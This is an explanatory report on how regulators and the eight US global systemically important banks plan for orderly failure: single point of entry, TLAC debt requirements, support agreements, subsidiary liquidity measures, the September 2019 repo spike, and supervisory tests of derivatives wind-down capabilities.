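The cap exists because a bankrupt parent may have to pay its suppliers and staff in full to keep operating. If bondholders have the same legal rank, each payment leaves less for them and gives them grounds to sue. The Federal Reserve found that these operating debts equaled 1% to 4% of equity and long-term debt at the eight parents, so they fit within the cap.

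The rule left less room for structured notes, which are bonds whose repayment depends on the price of something else, such as a group of shares. Banks often sell them to customers who want exposure to those shares but not to the bank's losses. A bank can still issue the same notes through a subsidiary, and subsidiaries can still borrow overnight and trade derivatives. Much of the cleanup therefore moves risky liabilities from the holding company to its subsidiaries without removing them from the group. The Federal Reserve argued that a subsidiary's lenders have less reason to run if they expect the parent's investors to take the losses, but conceded that this holds only to the extent that the market believes the strategy will work.

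The rule also sets a minimum for the losses the parent's investors can absorb. As the Federal Reserve adopted it, equity and eligible long-term debt together must equal at least 18% of risk-weighted assets, which count riskier assets more heavily, or 7.5% of a broader measure that ignores risk, whichever is greater. Buffers are added to this minimum. Long-term debt alone must equal at least 4.5% of the broader measure, or 6% plus the bank's surcharge for systemic importance, applied to risk-weighted assets, whichever is greater.

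The rule sets a separate minimum for debt because a bank has usually lost most of its equity by the time it fails. Debt due within a year does not count toward either minimum. Some commenters thought the minimums were higher than an orderly failure would require, while one wanted 30% of risk-weighted assets. The right level depends on how large a loss the rule should cover, and past crises are a limited guide to that.

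An outsider can examine the parent's debts more easily than any other condition for single point of entry, because large American banks publish the parent's balance sheet separately from the group's in their annual reports.

### Why bondholders might try to stop the transfer

A clean parent still has to get its money to the subsidiaries, and its bondholders have a reason to object. Suppose the subsidiaries in the example owe outsiders 900, and the parent's 40 of loans rank equally with those debts. After the loss, the subsidiaries have assets of 920 and debts of 940. On paper they could pay everyone about 98 cents on the dollar, which makes the parent's loans worth about 39. If the parent also kept its 10 of cash, it would have 49 for its bondholders, who would lose less than 1, compared with 20 if the parent supported the subsidiaries.

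The bank's lawyers would reply that nobody recovers 98 cents on the dollar in a disorderly liquidation. But on these figures, the bondholders would do better with the transfer only if the liquidation destroyed more than about half of the subsidiaries' remaining assets.

The result changes if the parent's loans rank behind the subsidiaries' other debts. The loans then absorb the shortfall of 20 first and are worth only 20. The bondholders get 30 with or without the transfer, and any further loss in liquidation makes the transfer the better choice for them. So the terms of loans within the group, which outsiders rarely see in full, strongly affect how good a case the bondholders would have.

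American law gives the parent's creditors several ways to challenge the money it sends to its subsidiaries. A court can reverse a transfer if an insolvent company gave away assets for less than they were worth, which lawyers call a fraudulent transfer even when nobody meant to deceive. It can also reverse a preference, which is a payment that favoured one creditor shortly before bankruptcy. Creditors may also accuse the parent's directors of breaching their duties, or ask a judge to freeze the money while the case goes on. A freeze of a few days could do as much harm as losing the case, because the subsidiaries need the cash at once. The Federal Reserve and FDIC expect each bank to analyse these claims in its plan and explain how it would deal with them.

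The TLAC rule requires each parent to describe what its bankruptcy would mean for holders of its unsecured debt. JPMorgan Chase tells them that they and the shareholders will absorb the losses of the parent and its subsidiaries. This disclosure makes it harder for bondholders to claim surprise, but they can still sue.

### Intermediate companies and secured support agreements

The banks addressed the legal risk mainly by moving the money early. While the parent is healthy, it transfers spare cash and other assets to an intermediate company just below it, which supports the subsidiaries in a crisis. That company does not file for bankruptcy itself and, in JPMorgan's case, has no debt to outsiders who might object. The parent's bondholders can still challenge the original transfers, but their case is much weaker if the parent made the transfers years earlier, while it was plainly solvent.

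Most of the eight banks had created such a company or adapted an existing one by the time of their 2017 plans, according to an analysis on Columbia Law School's CLS Blue Sky Blog. JPMorgan Chase reported in its 2017 plan that it had set one up since its last full plan in 2015 and had signed a secured support agreement to benefit its material entities.

Moving the money to an intermediate company does not guarantee that it will reach the subsidiaries, because the company's directors might prefer to keep it in a crisis. A support agreement obliges them to pass it on once set triggers are reached. The agencies suggest tying those triggers to the bank's own estimates of what each subsidiary needs, fixing the damages for a breach in advance, and backing the promise with enough collateral to cover it fully at all times. If the company doesn't pay, the subsidiaries can claim the collateral.

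Under Goldman's agreement, an intermediate company, Goldman Sachs Funding LLC, must provide capital and liquidity to 16 of the group's 18 material subsidiaries. The agreement includes a funding note, which ranks behind other debts, according to the definitions in Goldman Sachs' *2017 Resolution Plan* (2017). The parent also signed the agreement and has obligations under it, which suggests that some resources may still have to leave the parent late, when a transfer is most likely to be challenged. In its 2023 plan, Goldman Sachs (2024) listed both companies' ability to perform the agreement among the assumptions that might prove wrong.

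Banks argued in 2018 that these contracts should let them keep less money in each subsidiary beforehand, since the intermediate company could send it wherever losses occurred. The Federal Reserve and FDIC disagreed, calling the agreements "untested" and "an imperfect substitute" for resources already in place. A supervisor in London or Frankfurt can count the cash in a local subsidiary but has to trust an American affiliate's promise to provide it. If the supervisor doubts the promise, it may block money from leaving the country, and other subsidiaries may then run short. But if a bank places too much in each subsidiary, the money may be stuck in one that doesn't need it. The agencies therefore tell banks not to rely entirely on either method. They don't specify how much to place where, so the answer depends on the banks' liquidity models.

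### The first day in bankruptcy court

Single point of entry also requires a bankruptcy judge to act very quickly. Parent companies still guarantee some of their subsidiaries' derivatives, as Lehman's parent company did. The Federal Reserve's *Restrictions on Qualified Financial Contracts of Systemically Important U.S. Banking Organizations* (2017) limits the other party's right to terminate these contracts when the parent fails. All eight G-SIBs chose to comply by signing a standard protocol from the International Swaps and Derivatives Association, the trade body for derivatives dealers.

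The protocol's protection applies only if the parent either transfers its guarantees to a new company or has the court rank them above its ordinary debts. The parent must ask the judge for one or the other on the first day of the case. Bondholders would probably complain that they had no time to respond, since creditors would not yet have a committee to represent them. They would object to the second option in particular, because it puts derivatives traders ahead of them. One commenter warned the agencies that it could lead to lawsuits against the bank. The agencies replied that their guidance did not cover this kind of liability, though they expect each plan to include the bank's best arguments for the judge.

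Banks and regulators have tested some of this preparation. Several banks had drafted their bankruptcy papers by 2017, and one had run an exercise to show that it could gather all the information for a filing within 48 hours, according to the CLS Blue Sky Blog. Goldman holds dry runs, as well as simulations for its directors and senior managers. The Federal Reserve and FDIC told one bank in May 2026 that their staff had tested some of the capabilities behind its 2025 plan. Exercises like these can show that a bank can produce the right documents and figures in time, but not how a judge would rule when faced with determined opposition or whether a foreign supervisor would wait.

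### How the eight banks came to the same strategy

Bright and colleagues found that six of the eight G-SIBs described single point of entry as their strategy in 2015. Bank of New York Mellon instead expected the FDIC to take over its bank while its other companies were sold or went bankrupt. Wells Fargo planned for a temporary "bridge bank", organised by regulators, to run its core banking business. By 2017 only Wells Fargo still had a different strategy, and by early 2019 it had also switched to single point of entry.

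Choosing a single-point-of-entry strategy was not enough to satisfy the agencies. In April 2016 the agencies, jointly or separately, judged seven of the eight 2015 plans not credible, so those seven must have included at least five of the six single-point-of-entry plans. A bank could adopt the strategy on paper in a single filing cycle, but building the companies and contracts it required took longer.

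The strategy's name can also be inexact. JPMorgan kept the strategy in its 2023 plan, and in its 2025 plan the parent is the only material entity that files for bankruptcy. At Goldman, a trading subsidiary, J. Aron & Company, also files, and its business stops when it does. Goldman Sachs' *2019 Resolution Plan* (2019) already had both the parent and J. Aron entering bankruptcy. Goldman calls J. Aron a smaller entity, and its failure may do little harm, but it is outside the support agreement and has no contractual right to help. The list of subsidiaries that have signed the agreement is therefore a more reliable guide than the strategy's name for telling which parts of a group are meant to survive.

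### Which parts the law compels

The banks filed their 2015 plans in July, before the Federal Reserve proposed the TLAC rule. The Federal Reserve invited comments on the rule in October, and the formal proposal is dated 30 November. It approved the final version in December 2016 and gave banks until January 2019 to comply (ABA Banking Journal, 2016). *Federal Reserve Issues Final Standard*, written by lawyers at the time and published in the National Law Review, explained that the requirements make possible the strategy "favored by most U.S. G-SIBs" because they ensure that investors who cannot run take losses before lenders who can.

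That order of events supports the view that planning produced a strategy which then needed a binding rule. However, the strategy did not come only from the banks, since the FDIC had published a notice proposing single point of entry for its own use under the Orderly Liquidation Authority. The later comparison of causes covers how much credit belongs to planning and how much to the TLAC rule.

The TLAC rule limits what the parent may owe and sets how much loss its investors must be able to bear. It does not require an intermediate company or a support agreement. In 2017 the Federal Reserve said it was considering a further requirement to make sure that severe losses in American subsidiaries would pass up to the parent, but it left this out of the rule. The intermediate companies and support agreements come from the banks' plans and from guidance that, in the agencies' words, "does not have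 the force and effect of law". A bank that cancelled its support agreement would not break the TLAC rule, but it would risk a finding that its plan was deficient and the sanctions that can follow.

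## How to measure liquidity placed in subsidiaries before a crisis

A solvent subsidiary can still fail within days if it has no cash to pay clients and lenders who are withdrawing their money. When the parent forgives a loan to the subsidiary, the subsidiary's capital rises but it receives no cash. Single point of entry therefore also depends on how much cash each subsidiary already holds and how much more the group could send it in time.

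The Federal Reserve and FDIC expect each of the eight G-SIBs to use two calculations to work out how much liquidity its subsidiaries need. One tests whether each material entity could get through a period of stress on its own. The other estimates how much liquidity the surviving entities would need after the parent files for bankruptcy.

### What each subsidiary needs on its own

The agencies call the stand-alone calculation Resolution Liquidity Adequacy and Positioning, or RLAP. For each material entity, the bank adds up the high-quality liquid assets held there, mainly government bonds and cash at the central bank, and subtracts the net amount that would flow out over at least 30 days of stress. Debts to other companies in the group count the same as debts to outsiders. If one subsidiary has lent money to another overnight without collateral, the bank should assume that the lender will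 demand repayment the next day.

Suppose a London broker-dealer holds $30 billion of liquid assets. In a month of stress, outsiders would take out 40 more than they paid in, and the company would have to repay 15 to an affiliate. Its stand-alone position is

30 − 40 − 15 = −25.

Suppose a London subsidiary is 25 short, a Frankfurt subsidiary is 10 short, and the group's American bank has a surplus of 40. Their combined surplus is 5, so a measure for the whole group would show no problem. But the agencies tell banks not to assume that one entity's surplus can cover another's deficit or add to the parent's resources. The parent must therefore hold 35 of liquid assets to cover the two deficits. If the bank places some of that money in London or Frankfurt beforehand, the local deficit shrinks and the parent can hold less by the same amount.

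Banks complained that several of these assumptions were unrealistic, but the agencies kept them. Banks also pointed out that the guidance allowed different treatments of the same loan. If a parent has lent to its subsidiary overnight, the bank could assume either that the subsidiary repays the money or that the money stays stuck there. The agencies' staff replied that the model should account for any obstacles that exist, and that a bank could safely assume nothing flows back to the parent.

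### What the survivors need after the parent files

The other calculation is Resolution Liquidity Execution Need, or RLEN. The agencies define it as

RLEN = minimum operating liquidity + peak funding needs.

Minimum operating liquidity is the cash an entity needs to make payments before the day's receipts arrive, cover its expenses and working capital, and allow for delays in getting money from affiliates. Peak funding needs are the largest cumulative net outflow between the parent's bankruptcy filing and the return of market confidence in the entity. The bank has to assume this period lasts at least 30 days.

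Say the London company needs 6 to operate. After the parent files, its cumulative net outflow reaches 10 in the first week, 18 in the second and 21 in the third, then falls to 17 in the fourth as some clients return. Its RLEN is 6 + 21 = 27. A bank that looked only at the end of the month would estimate 23, leaving the company 4 short in the third week.

The bank may count more sources of cash under RLEN than under RLAP, including revenue and a cautious estimate of what it could raise by selling less liquid assets. But it should assume that its insured banks can borrow from the Federal Reserve's discount window for no more than a few days after the failure, and that the Fed will not lend to the group's other companies.

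The estimate also sets a deadline for the board, because the parent should file for bankruptcy before the group's liquid assets fall below the estimated need. If the entities need 80 in total, and the group has 100 and is losing 5 a day, the directors have four days to file.

The agencies' May 2026 letters to the banks also discuss "contingency strategies" for keeping critical operations going when resources are far below the estimated need, according to Gould's statement from the OCC. Gould calls the liquidity calculations and their capital equivalents "costly and complicated" and complains that the agencies introduced them through letters and guidance without first asking for public comment.

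### Choosing between the subsidiary and the parent

The agencies let each bank decide how to split liquidity between the parent and its subsidiaries, but tell it to consider how unpredictable each entity's outflows are. A large foreign trading company would therefore need a different split from a small domestic bank.

Forecasts will be wrong. In the example, the bank expects London to need 25 and Frankfurt to need 10. Suppose London instead needs 33 and Frankfurt only 2. The total is still 35, but the outcome depends on where the bank has put the money.

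| How the bank divides its 35 | London | Frankfurt | Parent | If the parent can pay | If the parent cannot pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All placed in advance | 25 | 10 | 0 | London is 8 short while 8 sits idle in Frankfurt | The same |
| Some kept back | 13 | 2 | 20 | Both needs met | London is 20 short |
| All kept at the parent | 0 | 0 | 35 | Both needs met | London is 33 short and Frankfurt 2 short |

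Keeping 20 at the parent solves the problem caused by the bad forecast, as long as no court, creditor or computer failure delays the payment. If the parent can't pay, London's shortfall is two and a half times as large as it would have been if everything had been placed in advance.

Even a parent that can send money to its subsidiaries may not have kept back enough. If London needed 10 and Frankfurt 25, London would have 3 to spare, but Frankfurt would be 23 short and the parent would have only 20 to send. A bank that trusts its forecasts more than its ability to move money in a crisis should place more in advance.

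### How cash becomes trapped

The idle 8 in Frankfurt could have helped London if the group had been able to move it. The supervisor of a foreign subsidiary, known as the host supervisor, may block such a transfer to protect the subsidiary's depositors and clients. Bankers call this ring-fencing. A supervisor can do it in a crisis by stopping payments to the rest of the group, or in normal times by making the subsidiary hold more cash locally. Each supervisor may be acting sensibly for its own country, but if several do it at once, a group with enough cash overall can run out in the places that need it.

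Cash already in the subsidiary makes a host supervisor less likely to intervene. Money held at the parent is less reassuring, because several supervisors may be counting on the same money. If the parent in the example keeps 20, London's supervisor may count on 13 + 20 = 33 and Frankfurt's on 2 + 20 = 22. Together they expect 55, but the group has only 35. The agencies argue that clear information about the size and location of each pool would let supervisors check for this double-counting.

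Supervisors also try to settle such matters in advance. Each American G-SIB has a crisis management group, led by the American agencies, whose home and host authorities sign cooperation agreements. The bank's plan must list what each country's authorities would need to do, or refrain from doing, and what would happen otherwise. This gives supervisors a chance to find disagreements early, but it doesn't settle whose depositors come first when cash is short.

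American law also restricts the movement of cash within a group. The surplus of 40 in the example sits in the insured bank, and sections 23A and 23B of the Federal Reserve Act limit the amount and terms of a bank's lending to its affiliates. The agencies tell banks not to assume that anyone will waive those limits. Taxes and operational problems can also hinder transfers. So even if every foreign supervisor cooperated, the group might be unable to use its largest pool of spare cash to rescue a broker-dealer.

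### What outsiders can see

The agencies ask for only a "high-level discussion" of liquidity in the public section of a plan, so banks can keep the RLAP and RLEN figures for each material entity in the confidential section. If banks published those figures, an outsider could compare 2017 with 2025 and see directly whether the subsidiaries had become better protected.

Other disclosures provide some of the missing information. Large American banks publish a liquidity coverage ratio, which compares the whole group's liquid assets with its expected outflows over 30 days of stress. Some also report roughly how much of their liquidity is held by the parent, by their insured banks and by other subsidiaries.

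The location of liquid assets does not by itself show whether each subsidiary has enough. If the London company's liquid assets rise from 30 to 40 while its expected outflows rise from 55 to 75, its shortfall grows from 25 to 35. An outsider who saw only the liquid assets would conclude that the bank had made the subsidiary safer. Comparing banks would be hard even with the confidential figures, because the agencies let each bank use its own definitions of operating expenses, working capital and the cash it needs during the day.

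Asking banks directly doesn't always help either. In JPMorgan Chase's *Q3 FY2019 Earnings Call Transcript* (2019), an analyst asked how much excess cash the bank could deploy. Jamie Dimon, its chief executive, replied that it had $120 billion in its account at the Federal Reserve, but did not say how much of this it could spare. So outsiders must largely rely on what they are told by supervisors, who can check whether banks have placed more liquidity in their subsidiaries relative to their needs.

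### The repo market spike of September 2019

Dimon was answering questions about an episode the month before in the repo market, where dealers and investors borrow cash, usually overnight, against government bonds. The episode is some of the best public evidence that liquidity requirements affected what banks did day to day.

On Monday 16 September 2019, companies paid their quarterly taxes and investors paid for $54 billion of new Treasury bonds. Both payments moved money into the government's account at the Federal Reserve. Banks' balances there, known as reserves, fell by about $120 billion in two business days (Anbil, Anderson and Senyuz, *What Happened in Money Markets in September 2019?*, 2020). The main overnight repo rate was 2.43% that Monday. On Tuesday it passed 5%, and some borrowers paid as much as 10%. The Federal Reserve then lent $53 billion in the repo market, and rates came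 down.

Banks with spare reserves could have earned roughly three percentage points more by lending them overnight against Treasury bonds than by leaving them at the Fed, which paid about 2.1%. BloombergQuint's *Why Jamie Dimon’s Repo Gripe Stirs Sympathy, Skepticism* reported that JPMorgan had taken advantage of an earlier spike in December 2018 but stayed out this time. Fed chairman Jerome Powell said he was surprised that banks hadn't done more.

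### Why JPMorgan said it could not lend

Dimon told analysts that JPMorgan's $120 billion in cash fell to $60 billion during a typical day, as payments went out, and returned to $120 billion by the evening. The bank would have been happy to lend that cash but believed it had to keep it for "resolution and recovery and liquidity stress testing". He thought many other banks were in the same position. During the previous year's spike, JPMorgan had held more cash than the rules required.

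Dimon's explanation fits the RLEN calculation quite well, because minimum operating liquidity includes cash for payments during the day. If the account falls from 120 to 60 on an ordinary day, only 60 is left there to cover larger outflows on a bad day. Dimon said the bank had to keep the account from going below zero during the day even in extreme stress, though it had gone below zero all the time before the financial crisis. Reserves lent overnight on Tuesday morning would not come back in time for Tuesday afternoon's payments.

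RLAP offers him less support. Treasury bonds and a parent's overnight loans secured by them both count as liquid assets, so a bank that swaps reserves for such a loan has as many liquid assets as before. *Recent Money Market Developments* (Anbil, Anderson and colleagues, 2019), a memo for Federal Reserve policymakers, similarly concluded that liquidity and capital rules in general did not directly constrain this kind of lending. It suggested that supervision may still have had an indirect effect by making banks' own risk managers more cautious. On this point, the released text mentions the banks' internal liquidity stress tests but not resolution plans, though the Federal Reserve blacked out part of the passage.

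Dimon grouped several requirements together, so his figures do not show how much of the $60 billion was due to resolution planning. His remarks about the regulators are more informative about how the bank treated the requirements: "We don't want to violate anything we told them we're going to do." A bank that has told examiners how much cash it will keep may well treat that amount as a limit, as Gould says happened.

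### Other explanations for the spike

JPMorgan had an interest in blaming the rules. *U.S. bankers seize on repo-market stress to push for softer liquidity rules* (Johnson and Henry, 2019) reported that by 18 September large banks were already using the turmoil to press the Federal Reserve for looser requirements. *JPMorgan cash hit Fed limits, roiling US repos* (Henry, 2019) reported that some rival banks and analysts thought changes to JPMorgan's own balance sheet had contributed to the turmoil.

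Regulation alone cannot explain why lenders held back, because money market funds, which are not subject to bank liquidity rules, didn't step in either. These funds lend far more than banks in the part of the repo market that uses a custodian bank, where banks made only about 5% of the loans. According to the 2019 memo, funds investing mainly in government debt had cut their repo lending by about $80 billion over the month before the spike. Many were unsure how much their own investors would withdraw to pay taxes, and banks faced similar uncertainty about their depositors.

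Afonso, Cipriani and colleagues (2021), in *The Market Events of Mid-September 2019*, find it unclear why the international banking standards adopted after the financial crisis would suddenly have caused trouble that week, since the standards had been in force for some time. They point instead to some banks' reserves, which had fallen close to or below the level the banks wanted, and to some large dealers' costs, which had risen because money market funds withdrew from a lending programme the dealers relied on.

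A fixed minimum may have no effect until reserves fall to that level, which weakens the objection. Reserves across the banking system had dropped from $2.8 trillion in 2014 to less than $1.4 trillion. Dimon made the same argument for a single bank by comparing it with the previous year. The explanation based on scarce reserves may also overlap with the regulatory one, because reserves are scarce when banks have less than they want, and supervision can affect how much they want.

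Copeland, Duffie and Yang (2021), in *Reserves Were Not So Ample After All*, offer the closest evidence on the mechanism Dimon described. They found that repo rates rose above normal levels when reserves fell at the largest banking groups active in that market, and that spikes were associated with delays in payments to those groups during the day. They conclude that substantially higher reserves across the system would probably have prevented most or all of the spikes. These findings make it more plausible that banks were holding back cash for payments later in the day, but they don't show whether banks did so because of resolution plans, other rules or ordinary prudence.

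Requirements alone may not have stopped the banks from lending more in September 2019. In a Federal Reserve survey, banks reported the lowest level of reserves they would be comfortable with, and the eight G-SIBs typically held about $200 billion more than that in total. In February 2019, banks had also said they would lend close to $100 billion against Treasuries and similar assets for no more than half a percentage point above the Fed's own rate. In September they could have earned six times that margin, yet the G-SIBs' repo lending barely changed. Either their real minimum was higher than the one they had reported, or something else deterred them, such as uncertainty about the next day's withdrawals.

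*Anatomy of the Repo Rate Spikes in September 2019*, by Kahn, McCormick and colleagues, concludes from records of when trades took place during the day that several factors coincided, and that none would probably have been nearly as disruptive alone. Resolution requirements may have been one of these factors, by making JPMorgan cautious about its account at the Fed.

### What holding the cash may have cost

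For JPMorgan, the lost income was tiny. Had it lent the whole $60 billion for one night at the main repo rate, it would have earned an extra

$60 billion × 3.15% ÷ 360 ≈ $5 million.

The bank's profit that quarter was $9.1 billion. Because it had so little to gain, even a small risk of trouble with supervisors or of missing a payment would have been enough reason to stay out. Its reluctance is therefore weak evidence that the requirements were strict.

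The overnight rate that highly rated non-financial companies pay to borrow in the commercial paper market also rose by 1.94 percentage points on 17 September, the largest one-day increase since the data began in 2001. The pressure mostly faded within days, but the Federal Reserve kept lending in the repo market and in October began buying about $60 billion of Treasury bills a month to keep reserves plentiful.

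A similar squeeze could do more harm if it came while a large bank was failing. Each subsidiary holds part of its liquidity in government bonds, which it may have to exchange for cash in the repo market to meet withdrawals. If other banks hold on to their reserves then, the exchange becomes slower or more expensive. According to the 2019 memo, many large institutions count on turning Treasuries into cash quickly under stress, but none was in serious difficulty that September, so the markets did not test that assumption.

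## How to test whether businesses can be sold and services kept running

Capital and cash keep a subsidiary open after its parent goes bankrupt, but its managers still have to sell it, shrink it or close it. Meanwhile, someone must keep settling trades, paying staff and running the computers. Regulators call the ability to sell a business quickly "separability" and the ability to keep shared services going "operational continuity". Both are harder for outsiders to check than the parent's debts, because they depend on contracts, data and people that don't appear on a balance sheet.

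### What a buyer needs

Before a bank can sell a business, it has to decide which companies, contracts, staff, licences and systems go with it. Dealmakers call this the perimeter. A wealth management business, for instance, may have advisers who work for the broker-dealer, client deposits in the insured bank and software that belongs to a service company. The bank would then have to move contracts and employees separately, often with the consent of a client, a landlord or a regulator. If the whole business were inside one company, the bank could sell that company's shares, and most of the contracts would go with them.

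Buyers also want carve-out accounts, which show what the business would have earned on its own. A bank that has never prepared them doesn't really know what a sale would raise. Suppose a business has revenue of $1 billion and direct costs of $600 million, and the group charges it $150 million for computing, offices and legal work. Its profit inside the group is $250 million. If a buyer would have to pay $300 million for the same services, the profit is only $100 million, and at ten times earnings the price falls from $2.5 billion to $1 billion.

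Each business also needs a buyer with enough money, the right licences and a reason to want it. For a very large business, the only candidates may be a handful of other large banks. Federal law also bars most bank mergers that would give one group more than 10% of the nation's deposits, though it makes exceptions for failing banks. If a bank names the same three buyers for each of four businesses, it may have a real buyer for only one or two of them.

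Bidders inspect the business through a virtual data room, a secure online store of accounts, contracts, loan files and staff lists. The seller's bankers can spend months filling it in an ordinary sale, but a failing bank may have only days. The Financial Services Forum (2026), which lobbies for the eight American G-SIBs, notes that in the 2019 guidance the agencies expect banks to be able to produce sale materials promptly for each "object of sale". In the same guidance, the agencies told banks to expect tests requiring them to produce selected materials by a deadline.

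The last piece is a transitional services agreement, under which the seller keeps running payroll, payments or software for the business until the buyer can take over. These agreements often last a year or more. They are hard to carry out in a resolution because the seller is also selling and closing its other businesses and may be losing the staff who do the work.

### What keeps the shared services running

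To avoid repeating Lehman's confusion over systems and staff, a bank first has to map its shared services: which company employs the people, which owns or licenses the software, and which businesses depend on each service. The map goes out of date whenever the bank changes a supplier or reorganises a department, so it has to come from records the bank keeps anyway.

Contracts with outside suppliers are a less obvious problem. The Bankruptcy Code generally stops a supplier from cancelling a bankrupt company's contract just because the company has filed. Under single point of entry, though, the subsidiaries don't file, so they can't rely on this protection. A data-centre operator under contract to a solvent subsidiary might be able to cancel when the parent goes bankrupt, if the contract allows it. Banks have to renegotiate such terms in advance, so that the supplier must keep providing the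 service as long as someone pays. They also need the right to let a business they have sold keep using the service for a while.

Contracts between companies in the same group need similar terms, along with prices that a buyer or a bankruptcy judge would accept. If the price the London broker-dealer pays for its computing isn't written down, nobody can say what its new owner should pay.

A service company also has to survive a period when its affiliates pay late. If it spends $500 million a month and payments might be three months late, it needs $1.5 billion of its own cash. Many banks put shared staff and systems in a separate service company for this reason, outside the businesses they expect to sell or close. Outsiders can sometimes see this structural change in the list of material entities, but it is harder for them to see whether the company has enough cash and whether its key engineers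 would stay. Banks usually plan to offer these engineers retention bonuses, but an engineer with another job offer may not trust a bonus from a group in bankruptcy.

### From a bank's claim to a real sale

Evidence about these arrangements varies widely in quality, depending mainly on who chose the test conditions and whether the bank could fail the test.

| Evidence | Example | What could still be wrong |
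|---|---|---|
| The bank's statement | The public plan lists a business as saleable | The bank may not have checked |
| Written preparation | Draft contracts, a sale timetable, a list of buyers | The data behind them may be old or inaccurate |
| The bank's own test | Internal auditors check a practice data room | The bank chose the scenario and knew it in advance |
| A supervisor's test | Examiners change the assumptions and set a deadline | Markets are calm and nobody is resigning |
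| A real sale | A buyer takes over the business | A healthy seller can wait for a good price |

The top two rows are evidence of paper change and the next two of capability. Only a completed sale changes the bank's structure.

A single supervisory letter can contain several of these grades. In their letter to Citigroup about its 2023 plan, the Federal Reserve and FDIC (2024) noted that the bank had a process for evaluating separability options and had identified parts of itself that it could sell, transfer or wind down, which is evidence of preparation. They reported stronger evidence on collateral, the assets that a bank pledges to lenders and trading partners. In a test that the agencies designed, Citigroup showed that its everyday processes could handle altered conditions of the kind that might arise in a resolution.

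### The derivatives test that Citigroup failed

The most informative test dealt with winding down derivatives. A trading subsidiary that is closing can wait for a contract to expire, agree with the other side to end it early, or pay another dealer to take it over (novation). The cost of each option depends on the state of the market.

Take a subsidiary with derivatives worth $100 billion. It expects to transfer 70 to other dealers at a cost of 1% and to end the other 30 early at a cost of 4%. The total is

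0.70 + 1.20 = $1.9 billion.

If the market is in turmoil, other dealers may accept only 40, at a cost of 2%, and ending the remaining 60 may cost 6%. The total is then

0.80 + 3.60 = $4.4 billion.

If the bank can't rerun its model with the new figures, it will send the subsidiary $2.5 billion too little.

In their reviews of the 2023 plans, the agencies found weaknesses of this kind at Bank of America, Citigroup, Goldman Sachs and JPMorgan Chase. According to the letter to Citigroup, the agencies gave the bank inputs that differed from those in its plan and had it simulate the wind-down twice, once on a short deadline (the "fast run") and once with more time to check the results through its usual controls (the "slow run"). They wanted to see whether Citigroup could produce accurate figures quickly in a scenario it had not prepared for.

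According to the Federal Reserve and FDIC, Citigroup's forecasting tools could not take in updated stress scenarios and assumptions. Its data were unreliable, and the controls meant to compensate for this did not work. As a result, the bank produced "materially inaccurate" estimates of the liquidity (RLEN) and capital (RCEN) its subsidiaries would need after the parent's bankruptcy. It also failed to show that it could model the wind-down counterparty by counterparty, which it would need to do to decide which contracts to deal with first.

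These failures affect the decision to file for bankruptcy as well as the derivatives chapter of the plan, because the board relies on both estimates when it makes that decision. When the agencies responded to worries about premature triggers, they also assumed that a bank could recalculate its needs in a crisis. In 2023 Citigroup could not do that reliably even in calm markets, when examiners rather than creditors needed the results.

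The Federal Reserve called this a shortcoming, but the FDIC called it a deficiency, the more serious grade, because of its "magnitude and impact." The FDIC concluded that Citigroup's plan was not credible or would not lead to an orderly resolution. Because the agencies disagreed, the milder grade stood, and Citigroup had until its 2025 plan to fix the problem.

Less is public about how the other three banks did. JPMorgan Chase wrote in its 2025 plan that its shortcoming concerned "further enhancement" of its forecasting, including its model of the derivatives wind-down. Such wording could describe a minor gap or a serious one. The repairs give a better idea of what was missing, and Banking Dive, a trade news site, quoted the agencies' May 2026 letters on each:

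- Bank of America can now use data from dates outside its normal production schedule. Before that, it presumably had trouble modelling a failure on an arbitrary day.
- JPMorgan can now change the economic and market inputs and update its estimates rapidly.
- Goldman Sachs can now sort its portfolio by trade and by counterparty, and vary its assumptions about how many contracts other dealers would take over.

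All of these concern flexibility. The banks already had models of a derivatives wind-down, but the models worked best for the scenario and date in the plan. A bank can therefore satisfy a planning requirement on paper and still be unprepared. The agencies discovered this weakness only by asking about different conditions.

### How the agencies decided that the banks had fixed it

In May 2026 the Federal Reserve and FDIC concluded that all four banks had adequately addressed the derivatives weaknesses. The agencies credited Citigroup with a new forecasting system that produces financial statements for each material entity and daily reports throughout the resolution period. Citigroup had also centralised its data sources, added data-quality checks and gained the ability to model several scenarios.

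The agencies based this finding on the 2025 plan and on reports by Citigroup's independent risk managers and internal auditors. Staff tested some of the bank's capabilities during the review, but the letter doesn't mention a repeat of the fast run. Its wording on counterparties is also weak. The agencies wrote that Citigroup had addressed their criticism by "representing the ability" to view and unwind the portfolio at that level, which may mean only that the bank told them it could.

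The agencies found the fault with their own test but accepted the repair largely on the bank's evidence. They had asked for roughly this evidence in 2024, when they told Citigroup to report on its internal testing and provide independent confirmation that the results were reliable. Internal auditors can examine a system for months and see far more of it than visiting examiners. But they work for the bank, and the earlier weakness had persisted despite the bank's own controls. A second fast test with new inputs would have been more convincing.

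In its *2025 Public Executive Summary* (2025), Bank of America said it could now measure the effect of a derivatives wind-down using "any business as-of date". Ten months later, the agencies credited the bank with much the same improvement. Their agreement makes the claim more credible, but how much more depends on whether they tried the tool themselves or read about it.

When the agencies reviewed Citigroup's 2021 plan, they found a shortcoming in the accuracy and management of the data the bank would use in a resolution, and in 2024 they linked the derivatives failures to it. The shortcoming was still open in May 2026, and the agencies don't expect to close it until Citigroup has fixed the weaknesses behind an October 2020 Federal Reserve enforcement order. A bank can build a sound derivatives model on a partly repaired data system if it checks the model's input data with special care.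 But the remaining data problems leave some doubt about whether Citigroup's new forecasts would be reliable in a crisis that affected other parts of the bank.

### What the 2026 letters found

The May 2026 letters identified no shortcomings or deficiencies in the eight American G-SIBs' 2025 plans. A law-firm analysis republished on the legal commentary website Mondaq called this a marked departure, because at least some of these banks had received a shortcoming in each earlier round.

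Besides the derivatives work, the letters dealt with three requirements the agencies had set in 2024: an assurance framework, contingency strategies for a shortage of money, and an analysis of the official approvals each bank would need at home and abroad. For the assurance framework, the agencies had suggested that each bank identify the capabilities it needs, analyse how well they work, confirm that the data its directors would rely on are sound, have independent staff challenge the results, and report any faults to senior managers. Citigroup had already run some simulations and tabletop exercises, in which managers talk through a crisis, but the agencies wanted something more systematic. By 2026 the agencies were satisfied that Citigroup had built a framework and begun testing in line with their feedback.

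To test the contingency strategies, the agencies asked Citigroup to assume that its subsidiaries needed more capital and liquidity than the intermediate holding company had. They concluded that Citigroup could identify the shortfall, find more money, send it where it was needed and explain the situation to its directors. They described its forecasting as "robust and flexible", which was very different from the judgement of two years earlier.

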